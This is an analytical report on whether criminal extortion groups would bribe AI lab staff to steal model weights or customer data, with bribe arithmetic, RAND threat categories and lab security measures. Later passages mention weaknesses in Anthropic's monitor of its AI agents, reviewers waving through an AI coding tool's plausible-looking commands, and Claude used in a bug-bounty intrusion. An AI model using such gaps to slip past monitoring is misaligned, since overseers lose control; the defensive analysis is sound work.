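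Later court arguments also concerned Saudi Arabia, not criminals. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports prosecutors' claims that Alfozan had been in contact with the Saudi royal family and that a Saudi military official had bought plane tickets for his wife and son. On 24 November a judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that the judge cited insufficient evidence that he had spied for the Saudi government. The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

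If the charge is true, the case shows that an employee can try to obtain secrets that a hacker might never find in a code repository. He still wouldn't count as a recruited insider without evidence that someone outside the company had asked for his help.

### Hiring from intelligence agencies

AI labs have been preparing for spies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and that Anthropic had recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab.

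The Financial Times presents these measures as defences against hostile governments. Anthropic gave a similar warning in a filing to the US securities regulator before it listed its shares in November 2026. It said people using false identities had sought jobs at the company, and that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure employees after they joined.

The hiring is evidence that the labs see their own staff as a possible way in, but not that extortion gangs have tried to use them. Anthropic warns that employees could be pressured, but the false applications are the only threat it says it has experienced, and they do not involve recruited insiders.

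### Has a gang approached an AI lab's staff?

There appears to be no public case of an extortion group trying to recruit an employee of a leading AI lab. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because the public would probably learn of an attempt only if the target spoke up, as with the Tesla and Medusa approaches. An employee might just delete the message, and a lab that heard about it might see no reason to announce it.

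A gang may also have reached lab employees through general advertisements. Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters advertised for insiders at companies that earn at least $500 million, and the largest AI developers earn far more than that. Someone at a lab could have answered privately, and investigators might have mistaken a sold login for a stolen one.

The lack of public reports of stolen weights is somewhat better evidence that none have been taken. TeamPCP advertised even five gigabytes of Mistral's code, and a group with a leading lab's weights would have a strong reason to advertise them if the lab refused to pay. But if the lab paid quickly, or the thieves sold the weights privately, the public might never hear about it.

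## Would model weights make AI lab staff worth recruiting?

Model weights could be worth a large bribe, but probably not to most extortion groups. A developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model wants to keep its weights secret, and a gang would need only one copy. However, few employees can copy the weights, those who can have a lot to lose, and the gang would struggle to find a buyer if the developer refused to pay. Customers' records are easier to turn into money, and lower-paid staff can often access them.

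### What makes weights valuable

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private, costs hundreds of millions of dollars. RAND, an American research organisation, explains in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a thief could avoid nearly all of that expense because the weights already contain the results of the developer's spending on data, computing power and research. To use them, the thief needs only suitable hardware and the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal.

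Once stolen weights are published, the developer cannot revoke them as it could a stolen password. Anyone with the hardware could run the model without paying the developer or accepting its safety limits. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one leading model, and possibly a second, whose weights had leaked permanently. It cited press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. Both companies have since published the weights of other models, so the leaks are a poor guide to how much publication would harm a lab that keeps its best models closed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025.

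TrendAI calls the AI sector "the next high-value target" for criminals who recruit insiders. It predicts that criminal demand for AI companies' employees will rise as those companies accumulate model weights, training data and privileged access. TrendAI's summary describes insider services in telecommunications, finance, shipping and several other industries, but it doesn't mention any advertisement for staff at an AI company, and neither does ITPro's account of the full study.

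Sophos found a criminal advertising in 2026 for an "OpenAI prompt engineer". That probably meant someone skilled at using OpenAI's models, because similar posts sought specialists who could use AI to help criminals. The ad is not evidence that anyone was trying to recruit OpenAI's staff.

### How could a gang make money from weights?

A gang with a copy of the weights could demand a ransom for keeping them secret, sell them, or run the model for its own purposes. It could also ignore the weights and use an employee's access to steal customers' data or keys. The answers in the table are inferences, not findings from real cases.

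| Scheme | Who would pay | How the gang could prove possession | What would stop a second demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransom for not publishing the weights | The developer | A sample that the developer can compare with its own copy | Only the model's falling value |
| Sale to a rival or a government | A buyer with enough computing power to use them | Hard to do before handing them over | Nothing, and the gang could also sell a second copy |
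| Running the model for other crimes | Victims of those crimes, or criminals who rent access | Renters could test the model | Nobody is paying for secrecy |
| Stealing customers' data or keys | The developer, its customers, or criminals who buy data | Sample records or a working key | Nothing for data, but the developer can cancel a key |

A ransom is the simplest scheme, because the developer knows what the weights are worth and can check a sample quickly. But the developer would have to trust the gang to delete them. LockBit kept data it had promised to delete, and a gang could just as easily keep a copy of the weights. The employee who stole them might also have one. The developer would therefore be paying to delay a leak, without knowing for how long.

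That delay could still be worth millions to a company that depends on one model. A developer that considered its model dangerous might also pay to keep it from other criminals. However, the same danger would attract government attention. RAND argued in 2024 that protecting the most capable models might become a matter of national security. A gang that threatened to publish one would probably face far more pressure from police and intelligence agencies than a gang that stole from a law firm.

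To sell the weights, a group would need a buyer who can use them and is willing to trust a criminal. A rival company would risk prosecution and lawsuits by buying them. It might get some of what it wanted through distillation instead, by training its own model on another model's outputs.

An outside buyer would have no genuine copy to compare a sample against. The gang could offer to answer test questions with the stolen model, but if the developer already sells access to that model, a fraudster could get the same answers from the developer's service. The developer has the original weights, so it can verify the theft much more easily than a buyer can, which makes a ransom more practical than a sale.

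A government has less to fear from lawsuits, but it has its own spies and hackers. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) reports that hackers aligned with China posed as an Anthropic employee and a former White House official to get the logins of AI policy experts. The targets did not handle weights, but the campaign suggests that such groups can pursue AI-related secrets without buying them from a gang.

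An employee who wants to profit from secrets may not need a gang. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, mentions a man charged with stealing AI trade secrets from his employer, Google, to start his own company in China.

Criminals have little reason to steal weights for their own use. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* found that most criminals misused existing AI models and tools because this was cheaper, faster and more reliable than building their own. Trellix's *Weaponized AI* describes underground markets that sell uncensored AI services and stolen credentials for legitimate ones.

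Criminals can also download capable models for free. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, one such model, GLM 5.3, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. A stolen model would have to be considerably better than the free ones to repay a bribe and the cost of the hardware.

### How quickly would the value fade?

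Stolen weights lose much of their value once a free model is equally good. Epoch AI found that the best models with downloadable weights had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026.

Another analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, estimates that open models lag by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. The private tests may be a better guide because developers cannot tune their models to questions they have not seen.

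The length of the developer's lead affects how much pressure a gang can apply. If stealing the weights and negotiating take a month, that is a quarter of a four-month lead but only a tenth of a ten-month one. The developer also has a reason to stall, because the threat weakens each week. A hospital gains much less by stalling over stolen medical records, which can stay sensitive for a patient's whole life.

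Weights may keep some value after a free model catches up, because customers also pay for reliability and support. An unreleased model could stay ahead for longer than the models in these comparisons. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) describes the models developers use internally as high-value targets for theft. An extortion group would probably gain most by stealing such a model shortly before its release.

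### Who could copy the weights?

Many employees at a lab use its models, but most uses don't require reading the full weights. The experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 report disagreed about how many people should have access to them. Some said weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

If 30 people at a lab could copy the weights and one in ten would accept a bribe, a gang would have to approach about ten of them to find one who agreed. Any of the nine who refused could report the offer. The 30 would probably know one another, so they might talk about an offer even if nobody reported it.

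The files are also large. RAND expected leading models to take up terabytes and thought this would make theft easier to notice or prevent. The Chinese model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion downloadable weights, which would take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each or 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each.

The size of model weights alone would not stop a gang, since Lapsus$ claimed to have taken one terabyte from Nvidia and the group that attacked Mercor claimed up to four. A large transfer is riskier for the employee, because it may leave a record and investigators would have a short list of people who could have made it.

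### What would the bribe have to be worth?

An employee breaks even on a bribe when the expected payment equals the expected loss. Suppose someone with access to the weights would lose $10 million if caught, mostly in future pay and company shares. With a 20% chance of getting caught, the expected loss is $2 million. If the employee has a 50% chance of being paid, the offer must exceed $4 million. It must exceed $5 million if getting caught would also mean losing the bribe.

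The table applies the same odds to people with less to lose. All the inputs are hypothetical, and the last column lists the access such jobs usually require.

| Worker | Loss if caught | Offer must exceed | Likely access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher or engineer with valuable shares | $10 million | $4 million | Possibly the weights |
| Office employee | $150,000 | $60,000 | Internal documents |
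| Outsourced support worker | $50,000 | $20,000 | Customers' records |

By this test, the researcher costs 200 times as much to recruit as the support worker. The real ratio could be larger or smaller, because the chance of getting caught depends on the job. A contractor who would accept $20,000 usually has no access to the weights, so the gang can't save money by recruiting one instead.

A gang could offer the researcher a share of the ransom instead of a fixed sum. At 25%, the highest share Medusa offered Joe Tidy, the developer would have to pay $16 million for the researcher to receive $4 million. The $4 million figure assumes a 50% chance that the developer pays. If the chance is only one in five, the researcher's share must exceed $10 million and the ransom must exceed $40 million. None of Angelo Martino's five clients paid BlackCat that much.

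The test fails for people whose main motive isn't money. RAND points out that recruiters can hide who they are and invent a purpose that fits the employee's beliefs. An employee who thinks AI companies are too secretive might give weights to someone posing as a campaigner, without asking for payment. Spies have long used this kind of deception, but the documented extortion groups have mostly just offered money.

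### How RAND ranks criminals, insiders and states

RAND's 2024 report sorted attackers into five categories by the resources they could devote to one operation. The report is more than two years old, but *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same categories.

| Category | People and time | Budget, up to | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
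| 1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Criminal syndicates, and insiders |
| 4 | 100 specialists, a year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

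RAND put criminal syndicates and insiders together in its third category because defending against either takes a similar level of investment, even though an insider usually has much less money and skill. It assumed that the syndicate starts without access to the company and that the insider lacks the syndicate's resources. A gang that recruits an insider has both access and resources, so it could be more dangerous than the category suggests.

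A fixed bribe of $4 million to the hypothetical researcher would be four times the full budget of a criminal operation in the third category, but less than half that of a state-sponsored operation in the fourth. A gang could instead promise to pay the researcher from the ransom, but the researcher would then have to trust the gang to pay.

RAND lists bribery among 38 ways to steal model weights. Its examples are two Americans who spied for foreign governments from inside US agencies and two US Navy sailors arrested for passing military information to China. It gives no example of an extortion group buying an employee's help, but the experts it consulted generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. RAND warned that the second of its five security levels, which consists mainly of good general practice, was not designed to stop them.

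Assessments published in 2026 still focus mostly on states. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports how more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts ranked what the field should work on. They rated a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as most important. None of their ten most important priorities was about vetting staff, although the paper covers vetting elsewhere. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI labs, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could bring the company business.

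*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* gives criminals more prominence. It treats insiders as one of the two main threats from models that labs use internally, and it mentions both foreign governments and criminal organisations in this context. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to protecting weights from criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments.

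### The best case for each side

The best case for targeting lab staff is extorting the developer, which doesn't require a buyer. A developer might have spent $300 million on a model it plans to release in two months when a gang sends it a genuine sample of the weights and demands $15 million, or 5% of the cost. Two of Martino's clients each paid more than $25 million, so such a ransom is possible. A quarter of it would be $3.75 million, nearly enough to recruit the hypothetical researcher. If the researcher believed the chance of getting caught was 10% instead of 20%, anything over $2 million would be enough.

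The strongest argument against recruiting lab staff is that the gang could earn more elsewhere. The plan works only if the gang finds a willing employee before anyone reports it, the employee copies the weights unnoticed, the developer pays, and the police don't catch the gang first. If each step had a 50% chance of success, which seems generous, the plan would succeed about 6% of the time. The gang's $11.25 million share would then be worth about $700,000 on average, before costs.

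If one victim in five pays and the average payment is about $1 million, as in Coveware's recent cases, an ordinary attack brings in about $200,000 on average. Four such attacks would bring in more than the plan to steal weights. The Qilin affiliate who complained of being cheated said he had attacked 14 targets in six weeks. He may have earned much less than $200,000 per attack, but he could spread his risk over many victims.

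For most gangs, the case against recruiting AI lab staff is stronger than the case for it. A group that already knows someone with access, as Kriuchkov knew the Tesla employee, has more reason to try because it can skip the most dangerous part of the search. A group that wants fame more than money, as researchers suspected of Lapsus$, might also try even if the expected profit didn't justify the risk.

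### What else could a recruited employee steal?

Most of what an AI company owns is easier to reach than its weights, and a gang may not need an insider to get it. Waqas (2026), in *Cybersecurity Startup Uses Claude AI to Hack OpenAI, Earns $6,500 Bug Bounty*, describes how the start-up Hacktron AI used Anthropic's Claude to help exploit security flaws, broke into OpenAI employees' accounts from outside, and reached an internal code repository. An extortion group that could do the same would have no reason to pay an employee for code.

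Customers' data is a more likely reason to recruit AI lab staff than model weights. People tell AI systems about their health, work and relationships, and companies give them internal documents. Buyers for such material already exist. In June 2026 TrendAI described an industrialised trade in stolen healthcare data. Criminals can also use personal records for fraud without specialised hardware.

A theft of personal data also creates legal pressure that a theft of weights may not. The company may have to notify customers, and it may face lawsuits, as Mercor did within days. Paying a ransom doesn't remove those obligations, but a company might hope to limit the damage by keeping the data off the internet. Even so, Coinbase refused to pay in a similar position, despite expecting the attack to cost it at least $180 million.

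Keys to AI services also have buyers, in a market that Trellix describes. The keys can become worthless as soon as the developer notices the theft and cancels them. A gang would therefore gain more from an employee who could keep supplying new keys than from one who handed over a single batch.

Technical know-how is the hardest asset to protect and perhaps the least suitable for extortion. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts about the methods labs use to build better models. The experts considered spying through people the most serious threat, partly because an employee can give away an important idea in a short conversation. The employee doesn't have to take a large file out of the building, and many more people know such ideas than can copy the weights.

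A gang would find it hard to prove that it knew a secret method without revealing it. The buyer would also need the computing power and engineers to apply it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a thief without these could sell the idea to someone better equipped, though the advantage it gives might last only weeks. It would be simpler for a rival company to hire the researcher.

Know-how and weights are therefore more attractive to states and competitors than to extortion groups, which can sell customer data through markets they already use. An extortion group recruiting at an AI company is more likely to approach a support worker or contractor who can look up customer records than a researcher who can copy the weights.

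## Which defences work against recruitment?

Prompt reporting has the best record, because it stopped the Tesla plot before anyone ran the malware. Tighter limits on what support agents could see would probably have reduced the harm at Coinbase. Support for most other defences comes from security companies' advice or from reasoning about how these deals work. AI labs have published long lists of protections for model weights, but Anthropic does not claim that its protections would stop a bribed employee who can already request access to the weights.

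### Getting employees to report an approach

The Tesla employee had never reported anything to the FBI before, according to the U.S. Department of Justice affidavit. Loyalty seems to have been his main motive, but reporting was also easier because he had taken no money and Kriuchkov left town after making the offer, giving him several days to think. According to Finfrock, who investigated the report for Tesla, the employee's manager passed it on to security and the company checked the story within hours. Nothing in the affidavit suggests that training prompted him, so the case is better evidence for giving staff a quick way to reach the security team than for briefing them.

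Briefings could still help. ITPro reports that TrendAI advises companies to prepare staff for approaches from criminals. Kroll recommends telling employees how to report and to whom. Neither gives figures on whether briefings change what employees do, but even a modest change could matter. If nine employees refuse an offer and briefings raise each one's chance of reporting it from 10% to 30%, the company's chance of hearing from at least one of them rises from 61% to 96%.

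Reporting also has to be safe for employees who have behaved imperfectly, for example by accepting dinners, discussing a price or waiting a week before telling anyone. If the company punishes them, the next person has a reason to stay silent. Even a sensible precaution can feel like punishment, but employees will probably take it better if they expect it. The BBC, for example, cut off Joe Tidy's access while Medusa was sending him login requests.

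Kroll also wants staff to report colleagues who show warning signs, such as working outside usual hours. Many honest people would show that sign, especially at a technology company.

It is unclear whether paying people to report approaches would work. Nobody offered the employee in the Tesla case a reward, so that case isn't evidence either way. Anthropic said on its *Responsible Scaling Policy* page in October 2024 that it planned an insider-threat programme to "incentivize risk reporting", but did not say what the incentive would be. A reward might persuade someone who would otherwise just delete the message, but it could also lead people to invent approaches.

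### Watching criminal forums

Kroll advises companies to search social media and criminal forums regularly for signs that someone is targeting them. These searches can find employees offering to sell access and recruiters who name the company. Some of the listings that Check Point found, for example, named Coinbase and Binance.

They would have missed the best-documented recruitment attempts. Kriuchkov used WhatsApp and then met the Tesla employee in person, Medusa used Signal, and the DemonWare sender used email. An email filter caught the DemonWare messages, so a company can screen some private channels. But it is unlikely to see an employee's personal messages, and it has good reason not to try.

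Kroll's own case shows another limit. The ransomware group's forum post asked for access to corporate networks in general, so an analyst could have read it without learning which company's employee would reply.

Monitoring also produces few useful leads. Of the 9,731 posts that Flashpoint counted in one month, only seven were notable requests for an insider. A company could pay for months of monitoring and find nothing about itself. It is more likely to learn which jobs criminals are recruiting from, so that it can brief the employees in those jobs first.

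### Making the offer less attractive

An employee weighing an offer has to consider the chance of getting caught and what they would lose. Courts decide most of the punishment, but an employer can affect the chance of detection and what staff believe about it. Kriuchkov spent much of his effort persuading the Tesla employee that nobody would trace the malware to him, which suggests he saw fear of detection as the main obstacle. Employers could tell staff in a briefing that Kriuchkov also offered to frame another employee, and that his gang never sent the promised advance.

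Coinbase dismissed the bribed agents immediately and pressed for criminal charges. This may deter others, but knowing the law is not enough on its own, since Martino, Goldberg and Martin all worked in cybersecurity and still attacked companies.

Low-paid contractors have less to lose. By the break-even test, a $2,500 bribe is worth taking for a support agent earning $5,000 a year only if the chance of conviction is below 5%. Doubling the wage would lower that threshold to 2.5%. Coinbase's lowest estimate of the cost of its breach, $180 million, would fund that raise for 36,000 agents for a year. However, a recruiter could respond by doubling the bribe, so better pay makes recruitment more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

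Coinbase responded by opening a new support centre in the United States and adding stronger controls at all its locations. Moving the work there may give the company more direct control over hiring, but US employees also take bribes.

Helping staff in financial trouble could plausibly make them harder to recruit. TrendAI lists personal financial pressure among the reasons employees turn against a company, and Goldberg told the FBI he had joined the BlackCat attacks to get out of debt. His account doesn't show that a loan or debt advice would have stopped him. The help also has to be confidential, because the employees who need it most will hide their debts if they think admitting to them will mark them as a security risk.

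### Limiting what an insider can do

Least privilege gives each employee access only to the data and systems their job requires. Two-person approval requires a second employee to agree before a sensitive action goes ahead. Both reduce what a gang gets from bribing an employee, even if the company never learns about the offer.

Fortune (2025) reported that the agents at Coinbase could access addresses, phone numbers, government identity documents, and partial bank and Social Security details. The table estimates what different controls would have changed, but Coinbase has not published enough about its systems to test these inferences.

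| Control | Probable effect at Coinbase | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Large, if most agents had no need for identity documents or bank details | Agents would still need names and some contact details |
| Two-person approval | Moderate, if it applied only to the most sensitive records | Too slow for every customer enquiry |
| Review of data lookups | Large, if it compared each lookup with a customer's request for help | Someone has to connect cases involving different agents |
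| Review of account recoveries | Small, because the agents copied records | More useful against SIM swaps and corrupt help-desk staff |

Coinbase's monitoring caught some of the agents, but the company did not connect the incidents until the extortion email arrived. Least privilege would have been the most dependable of these controls, because it doesn't require anyone to recognise a pattern in time. Coinbase has since invested more in detecting insiders and simulating such attacks to find weaknesses.

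CrowdStrike seems to have done better, since by ShinyHunters' own account it cut off its insider before his login cookies were of any use.

TrendAI recommends treating an unusual number of account recoveries, or manual approvals at odd times, as possible security incidents. It also recommends that fraud and cybersecurity teams share what they find. Kroll suggests precautions against corrupt security staff, such as auditing privileged accounts at random times and sending alerts to the whole team so that one person can't quietly delete them.

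Two-person approval may fail because the second person stops paying attention. Anthropic described a similar problem in its February 2026 risk report. Its employees often had to approve commands written by the company's AI coding tool, but this check appeared weak against commands that merely looked relevant to the task. Anthropic thought reviewers had probably grown less careful because almost all the commands were harmless. Companies should therefore reserve two-person approval for rare and serious actions.

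None of these controls would have done much to stop Martino. He needed to know his clients' negotiating positions to do his job, and he could pass them on in a private message. A client might have reduced the damage by withholding its insurance limit from him for as long as possible.

### Taking away the payoff

If a victim refuses to pay, an insider who was promised a share of the ransom gets nothing. A company known for refusing should therefore be a less attractive target for this kind of deal. But refusal doesn't stop an employee from taking a fixed fee, and the criminals who bribed Coinbase's agents could still use the data to deceive customers. Refusal may also encourage recruitment, since Coveware thinks falling ransom income has pushed some gangs towards bribery.

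Coinbase went further and offered a $20 million reward, equal to the ransom demand, for information identifying the attackers. CyberScoop called the move rare but not unprecedented. After hackers linked to North Korea stole $1.46 billion from Bybit, another cryptocurrency exchange, in February 2025, Bybit announced a $140 million bounty for help in tracing or freezing the stolen funds.

A reward like Coinbase's, of $20 million, could make criminals distrust one another. It was 8,000 times the largest bribe the agents reportedly received. But Coinbase announced it only after the theft, and an agent who came forward would risk prosecution. Police arrested a former agent seven months later, though it is unclear whether the reward played a part. A reward that staff knew about beforehand would compete more directly with a gang's offer.

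Coinbase also worked with other companies to mark the attackers' cryptocurrency addresses so authorities could trace the money. This is one of the few measures that could reduce the criminals' income from both fraud and extortion.

### What AI labs have published about protecting weights

When Anthropic introduced stronger protections for its most capable models in May 2025, it described a two-person approval process for access to model weights. An employee requesting access must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's permission at that time. The permission expires automatically.

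Anthropic also limited how fast data can leave the systems that hold model weights. Because the files are large, copying them under such a limit is slow, which gives security staff time to notice. At a hypothetical limit of 100 megabits per second, a 5.6-terabyte model would take more than five days to copy. Anthropic called the limits "preliminary" in 2025 and said it expected to lower them over time.

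In August 2026, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had further reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to systems containing weights or customer data, and had set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Its other published measures include hourly login checks for privileged cloud accounts and a ban on storing weights outside approved locations. It had also planned to place fake weights that would reveal an intruder.

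For unreleased model weights, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption, approval by more than one person and detailed logs. OpenAI also screens and trains employees and contractors, monitors for unusual activity and restricts outgoing connections by default where its models run. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) instead sets security levels for different risks. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April version raised the standard for misuse risks by adding measures against insiders to RAND's second security level, which RAND had not designed to stop insiders.

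The most important limit is that in May 2025 Anthropic excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the threats this security standard has to cover. Anthropic uses the term for anyone who has permanent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access, regardless of skill. Before May 2025, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The standard therefore covers an extortion group acting alone, but not one that has recruited someone with this access.

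Anthropic said in February 2026 that defending against these insiders would take more security investment than it had yet made, and that no leading developer met that higher standard. Such insiders were still excluded in August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's reading of the company's next risk report. The controls would still hinder a bribed researcher, since a colleague would have to approve the request and the copying would be slow, but Anthropic does not promise that they would be enough.

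An incident in April 2026 supports keeping the use of a model separate from access to its files. Contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key to several models, including Mythos Preview. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic said the contractors did not get any weights or customer data. There is no sign that an extortion group was involved.

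### What outsiders can verify

Anthropic and OpenAI cite SOC 2 Type 2 audits and ISO 27001 certification, two widely used checks on how a company manages information security. These checks are worth having, but the public can't learn from them how many people can reach the model weights, how low the data limits are or how often staff bypass a control. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that it was still working to reduce exceptions and bypasses.

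The details that would answer these questions are mostly secret. In February 2026 Anthropic removed part of its description of two-person approval. In August it withheld caveats on six of its ten main controls without identifying the six. The company has a good reason for secrecy, because the details would help a thief, but outsiders are left relying on its word.

Independent testing can partly close that gap. In early 2026 a researcher from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. That system monitors AI more than people, but the result shows that testing can reveal weaknesses that a list of controls leaves out.

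Outside checks may become more common. CPO Magazine reports that Illinois has passed a bill requiring annual third-party audits of AI developers' security safeguards. Stronger protection is less certain. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic now presents RAND's fourth security level as a recommendation for the whole industry, not as its own commitment.

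### The cost of watching staff

By January 2027, Anthropic wants to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by people as well as models. It calls this goal "eyes on everything". Such a system might catch a recruited insider whom colleagues trust, but it would also flag honest employees.

Suppose one of a company's 5,000 employees has taken a bribe, and the company's monitoring wrongly flags 1% of honest staff each month. Even if the system also flagged the guilty employee, investigators would have to rule out about 50 innocent people every month. Anthropic met this problem with its AI coding tool early in 2026, when its monitor produced about 10,000 alerts a week. Software filtered and summarised the alerts, and a researcher read roughly 20 of the full records.

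Repeated suspicion could also damage trust. TrendAI lists workplace culture and general dissatisfaction among the reasons employees become open to an offer, so heavy monitoring might encourage some of the disloyalty it is meant to detect. Employees who feel watched may also be slower to report a strange message to security staff.

Tighter security also takes time away from other work. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in spring 2026 and paused most new features. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays". Both companies were mainly responding to the risks of more capable AI, so defence against insiders accounts for only part of this burden.

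Labs can avoid some monitoring of staff by giving fewer people access to model weights. In 2024 Anthropic planned research tools that would let staff do their work without direct access to the weights. A researcher who can't copy the weights is less useful to a gang, and the company has less reason to monitor that person.
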